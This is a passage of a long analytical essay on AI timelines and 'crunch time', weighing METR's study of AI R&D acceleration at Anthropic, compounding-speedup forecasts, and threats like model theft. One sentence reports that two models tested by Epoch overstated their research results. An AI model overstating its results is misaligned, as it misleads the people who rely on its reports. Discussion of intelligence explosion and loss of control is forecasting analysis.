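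He concluded that people should start work immediately. He used Stuart Russell's comparison with aliens, which Colbourn later adapted, but in his version astronomers know that the aliens will land in thirty years. He argued that anyone who says it is too early to prepare ought to have a schedule showing what to do and how long before the landing to begin. This is an argument about lead time, but he also claimed that no agreed signal will come early enough to be useful. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait will do nothing until it is "too late to help much, in the best case".

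Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the 2015 letter, thought warning signs would appear well before AGI. He called them "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that other experts expected a much shorter gap between the signs and AGI, and that if superintelligence followed soon after human-level AI, it would already be too late by then.

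So far Yudkowsky has been partly right. METR's report in November 2026 alarmed many people, but it didn't produce the agreement that an alarm would. Within weeks wolajacy was arguing that humanity should hurry. Yudkowsky was less accurate in expecting people to remain in "our present epistemic state until very near the end", because forecasts have moved a long way. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes a landmark forecast from the early 2020s, centred on the 2050s, as no longer plausible, and puts the range of current discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky did allow that people might come to say timelines were shortening, but he thought they still wouldn't know how many breakthroughs remained.

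In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The trigger is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though the worry behind it is about running out of time for precautions. OpenAI didn't claim that AGI was near, and called the timeline "uncertain".

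The number may be within reach. If Shlegeris's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year also held for a second year, the chance over two years would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. The Charter's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", is also less demanding than his definition of superintelligence. But his forecast covers all companies together, while the clause is about a single rival. OpenAI would have to judge that rival's chances without seeing its best work, and also judge whether it was careful enough to deserve help. Because the rival would be a competitor, OpenAI would have a strong reason to find that the conditions hadn't been met. The wording is also loose, since the two-year figure is only what a trigger "might be" and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with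 Tyler Whitmer, the commitment survived the company's later restructuring.

### Who gains from a short forecast

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued on LessWrong that short timelines were spreading because they served the people who promoted them. She described an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers had called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. Of the five claims, she was criticising an arrival claim, though with a horizon of two decades.

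Her first argument was that a project that promises quick results can justify a larger budget. The Human Brain Project's founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros. By 2013 many people considered it a failure.

Taylor's second example was about rivalry. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project to build intelligent machines. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. Japan's project fell well short of its goals. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government funding. Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk, where people said that "we" must build AGI first because others would build it carelessly.

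She also thought the field punished doubters. When the researcher Gary Marcus pointed out limits of deep learning, other researchers told him to propose a solution or to go through academic conferences instead of the press. She argued that if critics of one route to AGI must offer another, the public only hears reasons to expect AGI soon.

Taylor mostly blamed self-deception and didn't accuse most of these people of consciously lying. She also said she wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away. A commenter objected that "lie" was the wrong word for honest but biased reasoning. The commenter accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic, but added that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence" and that most of the people they knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits.

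That last point limits her argument, because a motive to exaggerate is a reason to give someone's word less weight but isn't evidence of when AGI will arrive. Her 20 years don't run out until 2039, and the forecast she treated as suspicious is now well within the ordinary range. Her examples also fit some speakers better than others. A company that raises money to build AGI obviously gains from a short forecast, while a campaigner who wants to stop it may gain donations and attention but would also lose credibility if the forecast failed. Someone who wanted to exaggerate could do it with any of the five claims, and "the window is closing" may be a safer choice than an arrival date because it is harder to check.

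### Refusing to name a year

In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would transcend human control of progress, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. By 2021 he considered naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, he wrote that any probabilities he put into words might be worse than the intuitions behind them. He admitted that his behaviour implied a median arrival date well before 2050.

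Yudkowsky was partly answering a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022) summarises her estimate as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He argued that the computing power available rises over time while the amount needed for AGI falls as researchers learn more, and that AGI becomes possible when the available amount reaches the amount needed. Nobody can chart how the amount needed will fall, and he thought the human brain tells us little about it. He pointed out that the brain also uses about 20 watts of power, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought it was easier to predict a pandemic someday than one in November 2019.

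Yudkowsky wasn't perfectly consistent about this. Alexander notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But Yudkowsky's alarm didn't depend on the bet. His colleague Rob Bensinger wrote on LessWrong that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky was more confident that alignment was hard than that he could predict when AGI would arrive.

This is the lead-time claim with a very long lead time. If making AI safe takes fifty years, someone who expects AGI in ten years and someone who expects it in forty should both start today, without first settling their disagreement. The weak point is the fifty-year estimate, because nobody can measure how long an unsolved problem will take. If the work needs more time than anyone will have, research alone can't succeed, and people making this claim would have to call for stopping development instead of starting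 research.

The commenter Bensinger was answering thought the date mattered a great deal. If there was time until at least 2035, the United States and China might control the supply of advanced chips and stop anyone else from training dangerous systems. The commenter guessed that such an arrangement could last for one decade but probably not for two. Whether it was worth attempting would then depend on whether twenty years of massive effort could solve alignment. If most of the danger came before 2030, people might do better to abandon such plans for long shots. Soon afterwards, the same commenter wrote that a week of new evidence had made 5 to 15 years look most plausible. The commenter also wrote that it was time to "pull the fire alarm", though this was one person's judgment and not the shared signal that Yudkowsky said would never come.

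Campaigners have continued to express this kind of urgency without giving a date. The publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) describes the book as "an urgent warning" and gives the timescale as "years or decades". In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause, argued that a strong plan shouldn't depend on every small change in the forecasts, and that people discuss timelines partly because it feels like a game. Her argument is closest to the small-chance claim, because once the danger is likely enough to act on, a more exact date adds little. The argument works for a pause because a pause would help on almost any timeline, but she conceded that other policies depend more on the date.

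### Crunch time as a period to prepare for

In a 2021 LessWrong post, Eli Tyre distinguished crunch time in the broad sense, meaning this century, from "final crunch time", the last few months to few years before the deadline. Tyre sometimes heard people say that most alignment work would happen in that final period, and asked what people should do in 2021 if that was true.

Tyre proposed preparing the future researchers in advance. They would need access to the most advanced systems and enough influence for companies to use their work. In 2021 much alignment research was abstract theory, partly because there were no powerful systems to experiment on. Since that might change, Tyre suggested practising faster, more experimental research. Researchers could also learn the relevant subjects beforehand, find out how much rest made them most productive, and get used to adopting new AI tools, which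 might arrive every month. They could spend a week or a month each year working as if no expense were too great. Tyre also worried that they might panic or fall into denial, which would be natural reactions to such stakes.

All of this is early work of the kind Ord had advised in 2014, and it depends on recognising when the last stretch has begun. Commenters asked who would declare crunch time and on what evidence, and warned that arguing over whether to declare it could use up much of the available time. Another commenter said that AI Impacts, a research group, had talked about holding fire drills but never got around to it. Staff would have spent a day or a week pretending, for example, that the AI company DeepMind had just announced a system that could pass for human in conversation.

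Two years later, in *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman (2023) asked why time near the end should be worth more than earlier time. More powerful models would help with safety research, and researchers would have a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems looked like. Governments might be trying to act. Companies could also pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a model safe, which they can't do before the model exists. But more people would be competing for influence, and events might move much faster. He concluded that time near the end was broadly more valuable, though nobody could say by how much, and that many of the differences depended on people realising the end was near.

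Stein-Perlman's last question was whether slowing AI now would make it harder to slow AI later. Mostly he thought it wouldn't, because a policy that slows dangerous AI makes similar policies more likely in future. The exception was a company's lead over its rivals. A company that is six months ahead can stop for six months without losing first place, but only once. A ban on very large training runs could use up that lead by letting rivals catch up, whereas making computing more expensive would slow everybody by about the same amount. This part of his argument fits the window claim better than the early-work claim, because it is about an option that a company can use up. A company that accepted the argument would save its pause for crunch time, so it would badly need to know whether crunch time had begun.

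A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What's going on with "crunch time"?*, asked whether anyone would recognize crunch time when it came. It defined crunch time as a period when many decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out fall close together, with more weight given to decisions that are more important and easier to influence. This is a window claim because it concerns people's influence and doesn't require a date for AI's arrival.

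There might be no single period when the most important decisions are made. Those decisions could already be in the past, come in several separate bursts, or gradually matter less as people lose power. Crunch time might also come at different times for government officials and for staff at AI companies. A crunch time that lasted a day and depended on a single decision would need very different preparation from one that lasted five years and involved thousands of people.

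Even a real crunch time would be of little use as a signal if nobody was confident that it had started. The writer contrasted a world in which a person's estimate of the probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% with one in which the estimate stays at 48% indefinitely. The second seemed quite possible, because AI companies keep important information private and nobody had worked out what signs to look for. The writer still thought that companies and governments could prepare plans for particular events in advance, and that these would be useful whether or not the decisions came close together.

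### From the future to the present

Tyre and Stein-Perlman used "crunch time", in the narrow sense, for a period still ahead of them. By November 2025, Häggström was using the phrase for the present. The sources only partly support the conclusion that the phrase went from describing the future to describing the present.

Some people used "crunch time" to describe the present from the start. Grace introduced Ng as someone who "does not think it is crunch time", so she evidently took Bostrom's title as a statement about 2015. Tyre's broad sense of the term also included 2021 and the rest of the century.

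The narrow sense did move, but at different times for different people. In one forum discussion, a writer used "crunch time" for the period shortly before critical systems arrive, when alignment research would be much more productive, and said that it didn't seem to have begun. Colbourn answered that "we're basically at crunch time now", because the next generation of models might be dangerous. He also didn't expect research to become much more productive near the end. Researchers still struggled to understand the inner workings of models far smaller than the leading ones, and he thought they should finish that work before anyone built something more advanced. Another participant doubted that AI could ever help with the hardest parts of alignment, because people who lack the expertise can't tell which AI assistants to trust.

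Cotra, meanwhile, placed crunch time in the future. These writers all belong to a small community on a few forums, and a handful of their posts isn't enough to establish how common each use was in a given year.

Shorter forecasts can explain much of the shift to the present tense, without any change in what "crunch time" means. If it means the last few years before AGI, anyone whose forecast falls from thirty years to three will start saying that it has begun. But some writers also used the term for a longer period. Tyre's final crunch time lasted a few years at most. Colbourn's 2022 definition required only a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, which he believed the world had already reached, and Häggström looked ahead five or ten years in his opening post in 2025. By Tyre's standard, both could have declared crunch time too early.

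## The case that superintelligence could arrive within a year by default

Whether the last stretch in Tyre's narrow sense has begun depends on how far away superintelligence is. Most of the recent case for "within a year" starts from a single study, published on 5 November 2026, in which METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Others turned that measurement into forecasts of superintelligence by adding assumptions that METR hadn't tested.

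### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to prepare *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

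The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress was "around twice" as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

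Other ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

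AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower: it was limited to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely scores on them track real-world ability. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Bot Mutiny adds that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important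 parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other things, so the public has to rely on METR for both the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

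Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic used much of the same data, so their agreement makes a misreading less likely but isn't a second measurement.

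The scores might also reflect one big jump instead of a steadily faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show only a single step up with Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well. That would still be a large speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of computing power for it, in which case later models could fall back to a slower pace. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against that explanation.

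### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She wasn't part of her METR colleagues' study and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts from "effective compute", a measure of capability that multiplies training compute by the gains from better algorithms. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of theirs. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate, *c*, and algorithms used to improve at rate *a*. For effective compute to grow twice as fast as before, algorithms must improve at 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. That is 3 times if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range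 to 2 to 3 because the speed-up may be a little smaller and AI may not account for all of it. The calculation assumes that training compute stayed on trend, which METR's evidence supports.

The next step goes from algorithms to the people who invent them. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, and uses a standard formula from economics:

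rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on trend, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour. This assumes that labour and compute have equal weight. If labour had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the range would fall to about 3 to 5 times.

Cotra's last step raises the figure from 4–9 to about 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for this, so AI has to help more every month just to keep the pace at double. Her figure, which she calls very uncertain, assumes this has been going on for several months. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from giving each researcher a team of ten, because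 ten people get in each other's way. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) likewise argues that the Manhattan Project's physicists at Los Alamos wouldn't have built the bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying that AI made them about 12 times faster, but this is weak support. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, says the figure came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji, and that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised another Anthropic staff survey because the sample was small, because of how it was framed, and because METR's own research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Tadepalli also doubts that staff who say they are 12 times as productive would say they were 1,100% more productive,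 although the two figures are equivalent.

Tadepalli at first broadly accepted METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. His strongest objection is to the assumption that experimental compute stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but did not rule it out for experimental compute. A company whose researchers suddenly get faster has good reason to let them run more experiments, so he thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased experimental compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times faster without any extra help from AI. That would explain a little over a quarter of a 1.9-fold speed-up, and METR's guess attributes less than that to all causes other than AI combined. Tadepalli concludes that experimental compute mattered about as much as AI, but in Greenblatt's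 model that would require Anthropic to have more than doubled it relative to trend.

He also thinks the implied help from AI is too large to believe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as the point where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that. Tadepalli calculates that a company with a sevenfold acceleration would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute. That implies only about a 1.3-fold acceleration, and overall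 progress 10–12% faster.

The survey is useful because people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked about giving something up than when asked for a multiple. But it was conducted at OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and it asked staff to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already some help, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Cotra also wouldn't find the 98% absurd, since she believes Anthropic couldn't have matched the speed-up by hiring any number of people. Tadepalli himself expects the true gain to be somewhat higher than the survey suggests. A labour speed-up of around 10 is one plausible reading of METR's result, but a much smaller one would also fit if Anthropic had greatly expanded its experiments or if the index overstates Anthropic's progress.

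### Whether the speed-up compounds

None of this gives a date yet. For that, Cotra assumes that the speed-up will feed on itself. In the passage that Häggström quotes, she estimates that about a year's worth of AI progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace of research to doubling it. If the next doubling needs the same amount of progress, it will take only six months, because progress is now twice as fast. The one after that takes three months, and the next takes six weeks:

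½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 year

The three doublings Cotra lists take ten and a half months and bring the pace to 16 times what it was before AI began to help. If the pattern continued indefinitely, capabilities would become infinite at the end of the year. In reality the process would stop when software could get no more efficient, but she expects that limit to be very far away.

The argument depends on each doubling needing the same amount of progress as the last. Suppose the next one still takes six months, but each one after that needs *r* times as much progress as the one before. All the doublings together then take 1/(2 − *r*) years, as long as *r* is less than 2. That is Cotra's one year when *r* is 1, two years when *r* is 1.5, and five years when *r* is 1.8. At *r* = 2, every doubling takes six months and capabilities never become infinite, though the pace would still reach 16 times the old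 rate within eighteen months. The value of *r* is unknown, and a small change in it can move the date by years, but progress would still be very fast in many of the slower cases.

The one-year estimate also depends on how long the next doubling takes. METR's index implies that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in the last twelve months. If doubling the pace required all of that progress, the next doublings would take about twelve months, then six, then three, and so on, for a total of two years instead of one.

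Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, warned against treating faster automation and a self-sustaining explosion as the same thing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He split the feedback loop into three links:

- better AI provides more research labour, a link he now thinks is much stronger than he had believed;
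- more labour produces more total research effort, where a shortage of computing power could still get in the way;
- more research effort produces better AI, which he thinks is a little stronger than he had believed.

Davidson argues that the doubling has already refuted the strictest view of computing limits, which is that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. His argument holds only if compute for experiments didn't grow faster, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson thinks limits are more likely to appear later. For example, some algorithms may only work in very large models, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find or use them. METR found no bottlenecks, which is evidence against this, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

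Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the ability that full automation needs most. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. Using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

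METR's own tests support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which companies reward a model for good answers, has driven the gains in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

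These results are compatible with a large speed-up today, because at Anthropic people still choose the directions and AI does much of the rest. Linch takes the METR study as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than like running a business, so AI may not need all-round ability to be very good at it. But Cotra's later doublings can't rely on people in the same way. When research runs 16 times faster, people will slow it down if they have to make every important decision. The one-year timeline therefore depends on AI soon acquiring the judgment that Epoch and METR found missing, and we can't tell from the tests how soon that will be.

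Google DeepMind's experience is the best evidence that AI help needn't accelerate progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind had recently caught up with its rivals in public models. If AI help now decided who was ahead, a company that got less of it should have fallen further behind.

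Kokotajlo and others could answer that one accelerating company is enough, so steady progress at DeepMind doesn't rule out acceleration at Anthropic, and that DeepMind may be at an earlier stage. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, told an interviewer in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. His account gives a different impression from the October report, but it is weaker evidence than the index. DeepMind's steady progress makes it less likely that Anthropic's acceleration is a general result of using AI for research, and more likely that part of it is specific to Anthropic or to how Anthropic measures itself.

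### Six ways to forecast a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November relies on more than Cotra's series. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's figures to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about the same as attributing 80% of a 90% speed-up to AI. They then used six methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it extends | Date |
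|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at judging which research to do, improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
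| Davidson's simple model | The feedback loop, assuming it is strong enough to sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, although the forecasts for research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from automation. The research taste date is the most striking because it requires only that AI keep improving as fast as it has recently, not an intelligence explosion. The labour uplift forecast gives the latest date, which may still be too early if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them.

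The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data. The staff estimates, automation figures and capability index all come from Anthropic, and the filtered model takes its starting point from METR's study of Anthropic. If the index exaggerated Anthropic's progress, several of the dates would be too early.

The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. Less than three months before, the project's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. To get February 2027, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that did match. This is a sound way to update a model if its structure is right, but such a low probability for the present may mean the structure is wrong, and then the few matching futures could be misleading. Lifland and his colleagues looked for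 the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz had expected more, and thought that anyone making a major change to their forecast had been making a mistake before. A result that so many careful forecasters missed is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but also a reason to doubt that the same people can now forecast to the month.

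Lifland and colleagues give all six dates as default forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption matters more here than it would in a slow-moving field. Every method extends a trend set by companies working at close to full speed, and none includes the chance that a company decides to stop. If Anthropic spent four months of 2027 on safeguards instead of better models, its later milestones would move back by about four months. If progress compounds, the delay would also come before the fastest part of the process.

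### From AI research to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher isn't yet superintelligence, and Tadepalli argues that METR's study provides no evidence about the gap between the two. People who expect a long wait mostly accept that AI will get good at AI research. They think it will then lack data about other kinds of work, such as managing a hospital or negotiating a merger, where it can't practise a million times on a computer and get an instant score. Faster AI research gives them no reason to change their minds.

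Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself on a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he found the evidence insufficient for more, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that such an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

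Kokotajlo replies that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, are research problems. Once AI does the research, he expects it to solve them quickly and then learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. This is plausible for weaknesses that better algorithms can fix, but less convincing where the data doesn't exist yet and someone has to spend months collecting it, because a better algorithm needs less data but still needs some.

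Patel thought the two had agreed more than he expected, and that either probability was high enough to make a serious plan necessary. Erdil, though sceptical, also expects rapid progress. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel had recently moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

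Some people look for evidence of these broader abilities in AI companies' revenue. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Fortune reported in November that its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after rising about 144% in the second. If AI were about to do every job, one might expect customers' spending on it to grow faster and faster.

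The slowdown is only weak evidence against early arrival. Growth of 47% a quarter is still almost 5-fold a year, about as fast as the whole group grew in 2025. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how fast businesses change their habits, and customers can't buy the models a company keeps for its own researchers. A longer slump would matter more, because revenue helps pay for computing power, and research might then run into the limits that Davidson still considers plausible.

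Change in the physical world is slower still. Before METR's study, Cotra (2026) suggested in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but expect it to change the world slowly. She proposed measuring the speed of this change by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Someone who answers "two" and someone who answers "a hundred" disagree about the future far more than two people whose dates for AGI differ by a year.

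A low answer is reasonable if most of the time goes into building factories, running experiments and waiting for materials to age. These delays don't affect when superintelligence arrives if the word refers to what an AI can work out, but they do if the AI must outdo people in industry or war, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's definition requires. An AI might need months or years to acquire the machines for that. The delays also put time between the arrival of superintelligence and any disaster. Cotra gives this gap little weight in the most extreme case, because she now expects that the AI at the end of a full feedback loop could develop new weapons very quickly.

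### How likely arrival within a year is

For superintelligence to exist by the end of 2027, AI has to take over AI research by about mid-2027. Progress then has to speed up sharply without much more computing power, and the resulting AI has to master the rest of human work in the few remaining months. If each step has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance. At 70% each, the chance is 34%, close to Shlegeris's one in three. Each step needs a chance of about 80% to make superintelligence by the end of 2027 more likely than not.

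METR's study is strong evidence only about how soon AI might take over AI research, and it makes that plausible in 2027. It is weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and nobody has measured how much progress each further doubling needs. It is almost no evidence about whether skill at AI research would quickly spread to everything else. Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is roughly 10% a year if spread evenly. A default chance of 10% to 35% for the coming year therefore seems defensible. A forecast above 50% requires more confidence about computing limits and missing data than the public evidence supports.

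The case is stronger over a few years than over one. If the pace of AI progress next doubles in six months, but each later doubling needs one and a half times as much progress as the one before, Cotra's one-year timeline becomes two years. Even if the speed-up never compounds and the pace stays at twice its old rate, Linch thinks reasonable extrapolations allow superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable, but expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without one.

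## Ways an option to act can be lost before superintelligence arrives

Even if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, people may have fewer ways to prevent a disaster than they do now. For example, a thief could copy the best models, or training could take so little computing power that it could be hidden from inspectors. Each change would make a particular preventive measure ineffective. Some options have also become more feasible. Governments paid more attention to AI risk in the autumn of 2026, so people who want a pause have a reason to wait for more support as well as a reason to hurry.

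### Theft

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that developers would quite likely become unable to control their newest systems in a rapid intelligence explosion. A careful company would then want to hold a model back, but Christiano sees "a good chance" that the model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen, so a thief could carry on after the company had stopped. Patel's introduction names China as the likely thief.

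Theft of the leading model would take away the leader's chance to slow down later without losing first place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a pause gives the leader more time than that, because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. In Gan's illustrative example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its progress from the leader at first, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Theft would cut either catch-up time to almost nothing.

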